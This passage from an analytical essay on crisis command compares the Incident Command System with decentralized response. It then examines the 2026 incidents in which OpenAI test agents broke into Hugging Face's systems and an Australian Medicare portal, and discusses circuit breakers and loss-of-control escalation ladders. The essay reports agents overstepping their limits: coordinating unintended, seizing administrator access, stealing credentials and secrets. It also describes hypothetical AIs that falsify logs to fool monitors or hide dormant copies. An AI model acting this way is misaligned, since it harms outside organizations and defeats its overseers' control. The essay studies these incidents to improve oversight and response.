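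The argument is persuasive about tasks at the scene, but much less so about dividing boats or ambulances between scenes. Some of the evidence is also weak. Senior fire commanders in Amsterdam said they had little control in the first hours and could not think of a case where this had caused problems. But they may not have heard about such problems, and one of the paper's authors was a commander in the same service. At both De Punt and Eschede, crews needed information from outside their immediate surroundings. Groenendaal and colleagues accept this, but regard such situations as exceptions.

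Defenders of central coordination mostly have in mind the Incident Command System, the standard American way to organize an emergency response. Moynihan (2007), in *From Forest Fires to Hurricane Katrina*, traces it to 1970 California wildfires that killed 16 people and destroyed 885 homes. Fire services from different areas had no common terms or communication systems and often worked at cross-purposes. The system they designed has an incident commander at the top and usually four sections below, for operations, planning, logistics, and finance and administration. When several agencies have major responsibilities, their commanders can share the top position.

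Moynihan calls this a "hierarchical network". Its chart looks like an ordinary hierarchy, but its members come from organizations that keep some independence, so the commander also depends on trust. In the fires, terrorist attacks and hurricane that Moynihan studied, trust sped up decisions and reduced blame-shifting. Moynihan also found that the system takes time to set up and works less well when a crisis changes quickly.

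In 2004 the Department of Homeland Security made the system national policy, and state and local responders who receive federal emergency funding must use it. Moynihan noted that few people disputed its success in forest fires, but there was less evidence from other kinds of emergency. Boersma and Wolbers (2021), in *Foundations of Responsive Crisis Management*, reviewed later studies and found mixed results. The system seems to work best when few organizations take part and their staff are well trained and experienced. During Hurricane Katrina, people in Louisiana's state centre were still learning it two days after landfall.

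Groenendaal and colleagues discuss three of the best-known defences of the system, all published before their criticism. Herman Leonard and Arnold Howitt argued in 2010 that it had proved useful in many emergencies, and that practising it made more sense than replacing it. Moynihan wrote in 2009 that responders need someone to direct resources and settle conflicts quickly, and that their continued preference for the system suggests it has a value its critics have missed. Boin and 't Hart (2010) agreed that nobody can control first responders' every move, but thought the system gave organizations a useful order to work in.

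Groenendaal and colleagues reply that responders may like the system because it helps later, once the life-saving phase is over. They add that researchers tend to study command posts without checking what changed in the field. For example, one study of 22 Texas emergency operations centres during Hurricane Rita looked at how well the teams got on, but not at whether this improved the response outside the centres.

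The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Both accept that central command has very little control over individual crews early in an emergency, and the best arguments for central command concern resources and conflicts between agencies. To settle the remaining disagreement, researchers would have to compare what crews did with and without central direction in similar emergencies.

### Remedies and the problems they create

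Most practical ways of relieving the centre are versions of Galbraith's four strategies. One of the oldest is to limit how many people report to one leader, so that the leader can give each of them more attention. This is a basic principle of the Incident Command System. California's most experienced incident commanders listed this limit among the system's main strengths, but their professional opinion of the whole system does not isolate the limit's effect.

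A lower limit on how many people each leader supervises also means more layers. If the limit is eight, forty crews need five leaders, who report to the director. If the limit is five, the crews need eight leaders, which is too many for the director to supervise, so two deputies have to go in between. If a message takes ten minutes to pass through a layer, the deputies add twenty minutes to every question and answer. They may also leave out a doubt when they pass a message on.

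Delegating decisions below a set threshold removes work from the centre. A county might let district leaders spend up to £50,000 without asking. A model by Mookherjee and Tsumagari (2008) offers some theoretical support. In it, people facing a deadline do not have time to report everything they know, and the organization benefits from letting them make production decisions themselves, but not from letting them take over the contracts as well. By analogy, district leaders might decide where the pumps go while the county keeps control of hiring the pump companies. A threshold that is too low can create a backlog, as happened under Noem's $100,000 limit at FEMA. The limit was later raised, but other problems at FEMA make it hard to tell how much that helped.

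The main difficulty is choosing what the threshold for referring a decision should measure. A spending limit would send an expensive but harmless order of blankets to the director, and let a district open a sluice gate that costs nothing to open but may flood the next district. Referring decisions that affect other districts or are hard to reverse would be better, but applying that test takes judgement. Small decisions can also add up. If five districts each buy a fifth of the region's sandbags, no single purchase is unusual, but there are no sandbags left for the hospital.

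An organization can fully delegate decisions about immediate danger. American fire departments use a whistle signal to order everyone out of a burning building. Groenendaal and colleagues suggest that anyone in the response could give such a signal, because everybody has learned beforehand what it means. This is close to a *circuit breaker*, a protective stop that is authorized in advance and takes effect when a set condition is met, without a new decision from the top. However, crews will start to ignore the whistle if people use it too often or by mistake, and it only signals them to leave.

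Liaison officers relieve the centre by letting organizations settle matters directly. A fire officer in the police control room can answer some questions in seconds and knows whom to call about the rest. Moynihan's findings about trust support this, as does a simulation by Dodds and colleagues in which extra links near the top let an organization grow much larger before anyone was overloaded. Incident commanders also reported that the Incident Command System has trouble including public officials and charities that do not know it, and liaison officers could help with this.

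If ten organizations each send a liaison officer to each of the others, they need 90 officers. If each instead sends one officer to a shared room, they need only ten, but this recreates a busy centre. The officers also have to tell their hosts what they learn, or news can pass through a centre without its leaders noticing, as the Weather Service's report of two breaches apparently did during Katrina.

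A shared digital map can replace many phone calls, since people can look up where the boats are. Emergency managers call such a display a common operational picture. Boersma and Wolbers describe two views of it. In the "warehouse" view, staff collect all the facts, check them and store them where everyone can find them. In the "trading zone" view, people from different organizations have to discuss what the facts mean, because their training and responsibilities lead them to interpret the same information differently.

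On the trading-zone view, a shared map can mislead because different professions read it differently. If a road is marked in red, a police officer may think the public must keep out, an ambulance driver that the road is impassable, and an engineer that the surface needs inspection, so they will make different plans from the same picture. Boersma and Wolbers therefore favour discussion around the map, although this takes up some of the time the map was meant to save. They give good reasons for this but no experiment comparing it with using the map alone. A map may also not show how old its information is, so a street that was dry at noon can still look dry at five, even if it has since flooded.

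Another option is to separate the people who interpret reports from those who run the operation. In *Correcting Blindness in the Nerve Center* (Russas, 2015), the head of response at Massachusetts's emergency agency proposes a larger situation unit modelled on the work of intelligence services. Its staff would collect, analyse and share information so that officials busy with supplies would not have to. Russas found that American emergency policies routinely call situational awareness essential but give little guidance on how to organize or train people for it.

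The proposal draws on four disasters, including the 2011 Christchurch earthquake and Hurricane Sandy in 2012. Russas used each to illustrate one part of the problem, such as technology or staff, so the cases don't test whether the new unit would work. Uncertainty absorption would also occur in the unit, though its analysts could limit it by stating how old each important fact is, who saw it and what would change their minds. A larger staff alone is not enough, since the national operations centre had about 300 people when it wrongly reported that the levees had held.

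The last remedy is to have people report only departures from a plan. If forty crews report every half-hour, the centre gets 80 messages an hour, too many for one person to read at a minute each. If only the one crew in ten that has left the plan reports, the centre gets eight. The Incident Command System makes this possible because it sets objectives and issues an action plan, usually once a day, so everyone knows what counts as a departure. In the first hours there may be no plan, and in a fast crisis a daily plan can be out of date by midday, when almost everything becomes a departure.

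Silence is also ambiguous. Suppose 36 crews are on schedule and four are in trouble, but the flood has cut off two of those four. The director hears from only two crews and cannot tell which of the other 38 need help. Broderick's policy of relying on field commanders to report whatever mattered had a similar weakness during Katrina. A one-word check-in from every crew would help, if a duty officer logged the replies and told the director only which crews had not replied. Someone would then have to look for each of those crews, and where radio coverage is poor, many would turn out to be safe.

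## How fast did the AI incidents of 2026 move, and when did those in charge find out?

Asking people to report only departures from a plan works if they can recognize a departure. On 27 June 2026, a security alert went off at OpenAI. On-call staff traced it to a test of AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents were leaving one another messages on an internal server, which nobody had intended, but the staff advised that the test could continue. Two weeks later, agents taking the same test broke into another company's systems.

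The delay in responding to an AI incident has four stages. Detection ends when somebody notices a problem, attribution when somebody knows who or what caused it, notification when the people who have to act hear about it, and decision when they act. The stages can overlap, because people sometimes act before they know the cause.

### Hugging Face: two investigations of one break-in

The other company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. Most of the agents involved ran on an experimental model meant only for internal research, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards. The times below are in UTC and come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

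| Time | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent uses the message board, and there is unauthorized internet access | One team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | OpenAI's first security alert | On-call staff, who let the test continue |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken administrator control of the server | Responders, though their leaders did not know about the message board |
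| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again | Apparently nobody |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtain internal data from Hugging Face | Apparently nobody |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face machine | Apparently nobody |
| About 13–15 July | Hugging Face detects the intrusion | Hugging Face, which does not know the source |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | The public, still without the source |
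| 19 July, 12:03 | A new alert at OpenAI | Responders, who see no link to Hugging Face |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI starts to shut down the tests | Responders, who still see no link |
| 20 July | The two companies compare what they have found | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its models' role | The public |

After that first command, the agents needed less than 13 hours, between Saturday afternoon and early Sunday, to gain administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company's log of the attack contained more than 17,000 events. If they all occurred within two days, there was about one every ten seconds. An analyst who spent a minute on each and worked eight hours a day would need about seven weeks to read them. Hugging Face used AI tools instead and reconstructed the attack in hours.

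Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week, roughly two to five days after the intrusion began. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. This suggests that an alert may have waited over the weekend, though Hugging Face does not say so.

Attribution took longer. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous system of agents had carried out the attack, but not which model was behind it. On 17 July, OpenAI got in touch as a worried customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its own data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a summary of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, puts this a day earlier. Neither company realized at that point that OpenAI's agents were responsible. OpenAI had records of what its agents had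 done, and Hugging Face's investigators came across the name of an OpenAI server, though it is unclear when. If they already had the name on 17 July, one more question might have identified the source three days sooner.

OpenAI found out partly by luck. On 19 July, agents running on a different experimental model attacked OpenAI's infrastructure in a separate test and set off an alert. While investigating the alert, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July to get the credentials cancelled. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them, and according to Willison, this was how OpenAI realized that the two companies were investigating the same incident. Without the second attack, OpenAI might have kept believing it was only a customer.

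Responders began stopping the tests five hours and 34 minutes after the alert of 19 July. In that time, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, that OpenAI kept in a protected store. Three minutes before the shutdown began, one agent completed its assigned exercise. It is unclear how much of the delay responders spent investigating and how much they spent waiting for somebody to approve the shutdown. They acted before they knew about Hugging Face, so attribution did not delay this decision.

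OpenAI stopped all training and use of the experimental model on 25 July, five days after it learned what the model had done. On 29 July, staff found and shut down another version from the same family.

### What OpenAI's leaders did not know

The alert of 19 July was OpenAI's third. The second came on 5 July, after the agents' activity had overloaded the internal server and knocked it out of service. Responders took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the system, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know that the message board existed or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating. One team had seen an agent using the board about 40 days earlier, and on-call staff had known about it for eight days.

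So OpenAI's leaders lacked information that was inside the company. The company's timeline shows no sign of a backlog of decisions awaiting executives. The on-call staff had settled the matter themselves, as the principle of subsidiarity would recommend, but they did not see what it might lead to.

Their judgement is easier to understand because they were watching a test that asked agents to attack computer systems, so activity that looked like an attack was to be expected. During Hurricane Katrina, officials dismissed early reports partly because flooding is normal in a hurricane. In both cases, people already had an explanation that was partly right.

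Stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July, but the agents were back on the internet within about a day of the tests resuming. Still, leaders who knew that agents were passing on credentials and techniques might have paused the tests for longer, or treated the problem as more than a flaw in one server. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

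### Why OpenAI centralized its incident response

OpenAI has since decided to centralize and standardize how it handles such incidents, mainly because agents can behave in new ways that do not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. To recognize this behavior, a company may need specialists in security, safety, training and alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend), who work in different teams. OpenAI also wants to make clear who is responsible for each concern.

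The new protocol will list the kinds of behaviour that staff must escalate, including attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorized coordination between agents. It will name the teams that must join the response and specify who may pause work, isolate a system, inform affected outsiders and approve a restart. On 27 June the on-call staff apparently had no such list of behaviours, and the new one would include the coordination they saw.

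A centralized response can still leave some decisions to stop an activity to staff below the top or to automated systems. OpenAI is extending its use of automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning and its actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. The most serious alerts page security and research staff at any hour. If they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers a page.

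Together, those targets allow about an hour between a worrying sign and a pause. That standard would have favoured stopping the test after the alert of 27 June, because the alert was real and staff knew it. OpenAI, assessing its own product, estimates that the monitors it now uses would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. But staff had already received an alert two weeks before the break-in, so an earlier page would have helped only if it had led them to a different decision.

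Most of the protocol was still a plan when OpenAI described it. Its value will depend partly on how many false alarms it produces, because specialists who have to pause work several times a day will come under pressure to raise the threshold.

### Australia: 92 days to the Prime Minister's office

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI searched its records for other organizations that its agents might have affected. It found that an agent had broken into an Australian government website in June, before the attack on Hugging Face.

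The agent's task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. When it could not get the figures, it gained access to non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. This website belongs to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. In a statement quoted at length in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw anyone's medical records. The company's search also turned up activity on three other Australian government sites.

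In November the government services minister, Katy Gallagher, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to reconstruct who knew what, and the table combines its dates with those in other reports. Times are in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

| Date | Event | Days since the access |
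|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 a.m. | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 14 September | They begin to check it and warn technology executives | 87 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw | 88 |
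| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and national cyber security officials learn of it | 92 |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 95 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | 97 |

The access took place on 18 June UTC. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Albanese gave the same date. An early Associated Press story mistakenly gave 18 July.

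Detection took more than half of the 92 days. Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the access in June, and OpenAI found it only by reviewing what it described as billions of runs. Because these were its own agents' records, OpenAI could identify the source immediately and had only to tell the victim. In the Hugging Face incident, the victim detected the intrusion and had to search for the source.

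That took another 29 days. During that time the flaw in the portal was still open, and OpenAI knew of a way into a government system that the people who ran the system did not know about. No one is known to have used it in that period. OpenAI has not shown why it waited. The reviewing team may have been overloaded, since a search through billions of runs might well produce a long list of cases to check, but that is a guess. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report that the company accepted it should have done more to notify the government promptly. OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said that it should have handled its response better.

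#### An email about a "security vulnerability"

OpenAI sent its email to an address that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. Staff check the inbox daily. The email arrived before dawn on a Thursday, and nobody noticed it until Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours later. A reliable daily check would have found it within 24 hours, so staff either missed it on Thursday or left more than a day between checks. They began to validate the report on Monday.

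The email called the matter a "security vulnerability", although it also said that an OpenAI model had already used the flaw to read internal files. Every security team has a routine for vulnerability reports, which is to check that the flaw exists and then fix it, and Services Australia's staff followed that routine. Their chief information security officer, Garrett McDonald, alerted other technology executives on Monday to "a potential vulnerability". In March and Simon's terms, the case looked like one that a rule covered, so staff had less reason to refer it upward at once. A minister might have heard sooner if the email's heading had said that OpenAI's agent had broken into the system.

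The routine did produce useful work. By Monday staff were repairing the system and making it more secure, and analysts kept investigating overnight. They did this without waiting for the Prime Minister's office, which heard about the breach five days later.

The routine did not establish what the agent had done. OpenAI offered in its first email to brief the agency's security teams and supply evidence. The technical briefing took place 12 days later, and Gallagher said the government had not been confident until then that it knew what the agent had been doing (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). Part of this information shortage was therefore avoidable from the day the email arrived.

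The messages also show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before ministers were ready. They had some reason to worry, because on 16 September the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how it will track, investigate and disclose unintended behaviour by its models. That was a day after Services Australia had confirmed the flaw and about three days before the Prime Minister's office heard of it.

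Albanese announced the breach after speaking by phone to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The prime minister said the company had taken "way too long" to inform the government and had done so in an unacceptable way. By the time of the announcement, the government had closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems. An inquiry would also examine why Australia's own security agencies had not detected the access. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the information as not particularly sensitive, so the long delay probably did little direct harm, but it could have done a great deal if the same flaw had exposed patient records.

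### PHP: site owners who did not wait

In October 2026 security researchers using AI models from OpenAI and Google found and reported two critical flaws in PHP before these had caused widespread damage. An estimated 70 per cent of websites use the programming language. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

Word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before site owners could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation (which runs Wikipedia) and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

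Conditions were close to ideal for leaving the decision to each site's owner. The fault lay in code that everyone could inspect, so nobody had to work out who was responsible. Each owner knew whether its site ran on PHP and could judge how long its readers could manage without the site, so none needed a national centre to decide for it. There was no scarce resource to divide, and one owner's decision to restrict a site did not endanger anybody else's.

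By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass exploitation (*PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, 2026). The restrictions, which kept readers from fully using some sites, may have helped, or the attacks may have been harder to carry out than people feared.

The leak gave owners a reason to protect themselves, but it could also have shown attackers where to look. OpenAI's private email to Services Australia avoided that risk, but the flaw stayed open while the email sat in an inbox.

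### Where the time went

| Incident | Detection | Attribution | Notification | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2–5 days, by Hugging Face | A further 5–7 days, until 20 July | The same day between the companies, and a day later for the public | OpenAI began to stop the tests 5½ hours after its alert of 19 July |
| Australia | 54 days, by OpenAI | None needed | 29 days to the agency and 9 more to the Prime Minister's office | Repairs under way within 4 days of the email, and the portal closed within 14 |
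| PHP | Researchers found the flaws in audits | None needed | Word leaked early | Each site owner decided alone |

Faster decisions at the top would have saved little time in the first two incidents. The Prime Minister's office knew about the Australian breach for only the last five of the 97 days before it became public, and officials spent three of those days waiting for the technical briefing. At OpenAI, 22 days passed between the first alert and the shutdown of the tests. If somebody had approved the shutdown as soon as the 19 July alert went off, it would have come five and a half hours sooner, but still six days after the agents had finished with Hugging Face.

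For most of the time, then, the people in charge had either no reports about these incidents or reports that left out the important part, so their problem was not overload. During Katrina, officials in Washington had accurate messages in their inboxes on the first night, while the Australian prime minister had no report for three months.

Overload lower down is harder to rule out. On-call staff at OpenAI may have been handling many other alerts on 27 June, and Services Australia's inbox may have been full of trivial tip-offs on the day nobody noticed OpenAI's email. Either would count as a bottleneck, though well below the top. To find out, an investigator would need to know how many alerts and emails arrived on those days and how many people were there to read them.

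## Does machine speed make overload at the top worse?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face worked much faster than people could follow, but OpenAI's leaders had too few reports, so fast machines don't automatically overload the people at the top. "Machine speed" can mean that more events arrive each hour, that there is less time for each decision, or that each event is harder to interpret. Each of these can happen without the others and calls for a different remedy.

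### More events per hour

Jackson (2026) writes in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that damaging AI incidents may become persistent as companies connect autonomous agents to economic and technical systems. In a command centre already close to capacity, even a modest rise in cases would lengthen waits sharply.

Leaders at the top handle decisions rather than individual machine actions, so an agent that works a thousand times faster produces a longer log but doesn't necessarily give them more to decide. For example, a single decision to stop OpenAI's test would have ended thousands of actions against Hugging Face.

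This objection is weaker when one system harms many organizations. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that a mid-sized firm runs for commercial cyber operations. Over several weeks, it breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extracting payments from them.

Suppose there are 300 victims, and one in 20 has a question that only the national centre can settle, such as whether a hospital may cut itself off from a shared records network. Fifteen cases then arrive almost together, and a centre that settles 12 an hour finishes them in 75 minutes. It stays overloaded longer only if similar incidents keep coming, and there was little sign of that at the top in 2026. When the PHP flaws threatened a large share of the world's websites, site owners decided for themselves and no central queue formed.

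### Shorter decision windows

A centre with no queue at all can still be too slow. Let R be the time a report takes to reach the centre plus the time an order takes to get back, and let w be the decision window. In the standard queue, with λ cases arriving and a capacity of μ an hour, the chance that a decision takes effect in time is

P = 1 − e^(−(μ − λ)(w − R)) if w is longer than R, and zero otherwise.

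The table assumes that the centre can make 12 decisions an hour and that messages take 30 minutes in total.

| Decision window | Centre with nothing else to do | 6 cases an hour | 11.4 cases an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 59% |
| 1 hour | Over 99% | 95% | 26% |
| 35 minutes | 63% | 39% | 5% |
| 20 minutes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Deputies or delegation would help the busy centre when the window is two hours, because its problem is then the queue. But when the window is 20 minutes, even an idle centre fails every time, because the order cannot get back before the window closes. Extra staff at the top would make no difference in that case. Messages would have to travel faster, or somebody would have to decide at the scene or in advance.

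Some AI incidents develop more slowly. In an *AI loss-of-control incident*, an AI system operates outside anyone's control, and regaining control is costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) includes "slow capture", in which institutions come to depend on AI over several years while people lose the skills to manage without it. A cabinet has time to discuss slow capture, but it may never seem urgent enough to reach the agenda.

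The warning scale in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* would also give leaders several chances to step in if control failed in the order it lists: isolated incidents in deployed systems, then widespread incidents and measurable harm, then a fundamental compromise of control. But the scale ranks the levels by severity and doesn't indicate how long each would last, and a system could pass through several of them in an afternoon.

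The sensible response therefore depends on how much time there is to act. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends promptly containing harms that are frequent and spread quickly, and steadily monitoring those that build up over time. For harms that may be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing models and setting thresholds before release, and keeping the ability to shut a system down or return to an earlier version.

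### Events that are harder to interpret

In 2025 RAND, an American research organization, ran four exercises in which officials, former officials and analysts played senior members of the president's National Security Council. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*).

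The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed, and the options were incompatible. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted China's quick help in locking down networks. Daft and Lengel called this kind of ambiguity equivocality, and more frequent reports of damage would not have resolved it.

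Difficult cases can also overload a centre even if the total number of cases does not rise. If a director needs 20 minutes for each decision instead of five, capacity falls from 12 an hour to three. A centre that receives six cases an hour would go from being idle half the time to adding three cases to its backlog every hour.

An AI system might also deceive the people watching it. Colgan and colleagues imagine an agent that gives its own firm falsified logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. During Hurricane Katrina, contradictory reports at least gave officials a reason to check. In this scenario, the false reports would all agree, so no contradiction would prompt a check.

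This argument has limits. Gruetzemacher suggests that catastrophic incidents may often be easier to detect and verify than milder ones. The RAND scenario left out the attacker's identity by design, so the exercises show how officials behave when they can't identify an attacker, but not how often that will happen. The players also found measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

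Shorter windows are the hardest of the three effects for a centre to fix by working better. They are also the strongest reason to use circuit breakers, which are protective stops that people authorize in advance.

### What a five-second pause did in 2010

Financial markets have used such stops for years. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by nearly 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent. Most of the fall happened within minutes, and the index soon recovered much of it.

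According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a fund manager used a program to sell about 35,000 E-Mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index, between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. At 2:45:28, an automatic mechanism at the exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, more buyers appeared, and prices steadied and began to recover.

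CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause let traders enter, change or cancel orders, and that this led to the rally. The company was judging its own mechanism, but the regulators' sequence of events is consistent with its account. Managers at the exchange could not have met in five seconds, but they had made the important decision long before, when they chose what would trigger the pause.

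The program kept selling after the pause, until 2:51, by then into a rising market, and a second shortage of buyers began at about 2:45 in individual shares. The following month, regulators extended such pauses to individual shares, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). If a share's price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, every American exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes. An advisory committee thought that the futures pause had worked well but that five seconds might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

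It is much harder to write a rule like that for an AI system. A share price is a single public number, and checking whether it has moved by 10 per cent takes only arithmetic, but no single number shows that an AI system is out of control. An engineer could disconnect any agent that contacts more than a set number of outside computers in a minute. But a harmless agent might exceed that limit when busy, and a hostile one might learn the limit and stay just below it.

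An exchange also controls the place where trading happens. A developer can stop a model on its own machines, but copies may be running on somebody else's. Colgan and colleagues list such copies as the main reason a developer's shutdown might fail.

The harm from stopping varies too. A trader who waits five seconds usually loses little, but suddenly halting a model that a hospital uses to schedule operations or a utility uses to balance its load could do harm. Market halts can also last much longer than planned. In August 2013, an overloaded data system stopped trading on the Nasdaq exchange for about three hours.

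### Automatic stops for accidents, escalation for adversaries

Gruetzemacher proposes using circuit breakers for some AI loss-of-control incidents and human decisions for others. The proposal covers only incidents that threaten catastrophe. Gruetzemacher sees no point in planning a response to situations where regaining control would be impossible and recommends preventing them, for example by giving people a physical way to shut down energy systems, one that nobody can bypass through software.

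When regaining control would be extremely costly but possible, the choice depends on whether the system is working against people. In an *accidental* incident, people lose control because of how systems interact, for example when many agents compete for electricity or money faster than anyone can intervene. Disconnecting the agents from each other should end the problem, so a circuit breaker can act immediately and people can reset it later.

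In an *adversarial* incident, the AI system is trying to undermine human control and will adapt to what people do. For these incidents, Gruetzemacher recommends a series of increasingly severe measures, borrowed from the escalation ladders of nuclear strategy. A more senior person has to authorize each step, and it stays in force until someone verifies that the threat is gone.

| Severity | Accidental incident | Adversarial incident |
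|---|---|---|
| Class 0: no significant restrictions on critical infrastructure | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, compulsory human checks | Closer monitoring, isolation of the system, other AI systems deployed against it |
| Class 1: significant restrictions | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks | Network shutdowns, denial of computing facilities, an international response |
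| Class 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutdown of power and production |

The scheme requires people to know which kind of incident they face. Finding out may take time, and the players in RAND's exercises could not tell whether the attacker was a government or a machine. Gruetzemacher accepts that recognizing the difference is very important but leaves detection and verification outside the framework. Some of the proposed circuit breakers are also not automatic, since a regulator still has to decide to order an emergency shutdown.

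The fastest adversarial incidents are a harder problem. Gruetzemacher describes a short period just after a capable system escapes, when it still depends on computers that people can identify and has not yet spread copies of itself. The system would be easiest to stop during this period, and waiting for a senior official would do the most harm.

Authorizing the mildest measures in advance, for both accidents and attacks, would partly address this problem. Developers can isolate one system without outside help and with relatively little disruption. An automatic stop could isolate it immediately, and people could then work out whether the cause was an accident or an adversary before considering anything harsher.

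### False alarms, costs and restarting

When emergencies are rare, false alarms can far outnumber real ones. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent tasks a day, and its circuit breaker wrongly stops one in 10,000, or ten a day. If a real emergency occurs once in a hundred days, only about one stop in a thousand is justified. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, warns that false positives erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while missed cases let harm build up unnoticed.

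How many false alarms are acceptable depends on the cost of a stop. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, H the harm that stopping now would prevent, and C the cost of stopping. A stop is worthwhile when

pH > C.

In an invented example, isolating a test server costs £10,000 and could prevent £10 million of damage, so it is worth doing if the chance of preventing that damage exceeds 0.1 per cent. If closing a region's data centres costs £500 million and could prevent £1 billion of damage, the chance has to exceed 50 per cent. Cheap measures can therefore be automated even if most prove unnecessary, but expensive ones need evidence, which takes time to collect, and somebody who can answer for the consequences.

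Gruetzemacher suggests that a government should move to a harsher class of measures once the damage from an incident roughly matches the damage those measures would cause. This would be too late for a fast-growing incident. If damage doubles every hour, a two-hour discussion starting at that point lets it quadruple. The government would do better to compare the damage the measures would cause with the damage still to come from the incident.

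Gruetzemacher considers circuit breakers generally unsuitable for Class 2, because a false alarm could cut off food, water and medical care. They might be suitable, with extreme thresholds, for incidents in which people can no longer respond properly.

After a stop, someone has to decide whether to restart. On the futures exchange, trading resumed automatically after five seconds. An AI system may need a much longer check, and Gruetzemacher recommends restarting it in a limited "safe mode" for diagnosis until people have confirmed that the threat is gone. An adversarial system might have hidden dormant copies of itself that could restart once people relax the restrictions.

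This moves work to a different point without removing it. Reviewing ten false stops a day at half an hour each takes five hours. If the apex must approve every restart, the breaker has created a new queue there. Unlike the original decision to stop, most restarts can wait, though not for long when a hospital system is down. Someone below the apex could approve routine restarts, preferably not the team whose work was interrupted, since they will be eager to resume.

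Circuit breakers can also fail. Gruetzemacher wants them to disconnect the system if anyone tampers with them. That is a good default for a test server, but it could be dangerous for software that keeps a power station stable.

### Decisions that still need a government

Some measures are beyond any developer's power. Colgan and colleagues list the ways of stopping an AI system in order of escalation. Developers, the firms that use their models and cloud providers can take the early steps, which are noticing the problem, cutting off network access and credentials, and shutting down the model. After that, the operator would have to close the data centre. If that failed, someone would have to cut the data centre's electricity or make network companies disconnect it.

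American officials could not lawfully cut power to a data centre quickly. If the operator was unwilling or unreachable, a court order might let them proceed, but getting one would take time. Officials would also have to find the right building, and its backup generators might keep it running, as they did at data centres in two recent events. If an agent can move to other computers faster than officials can detect it and issue an order, cutting the power probably won't stop it. A central decision would then be necessary but would still come too late.

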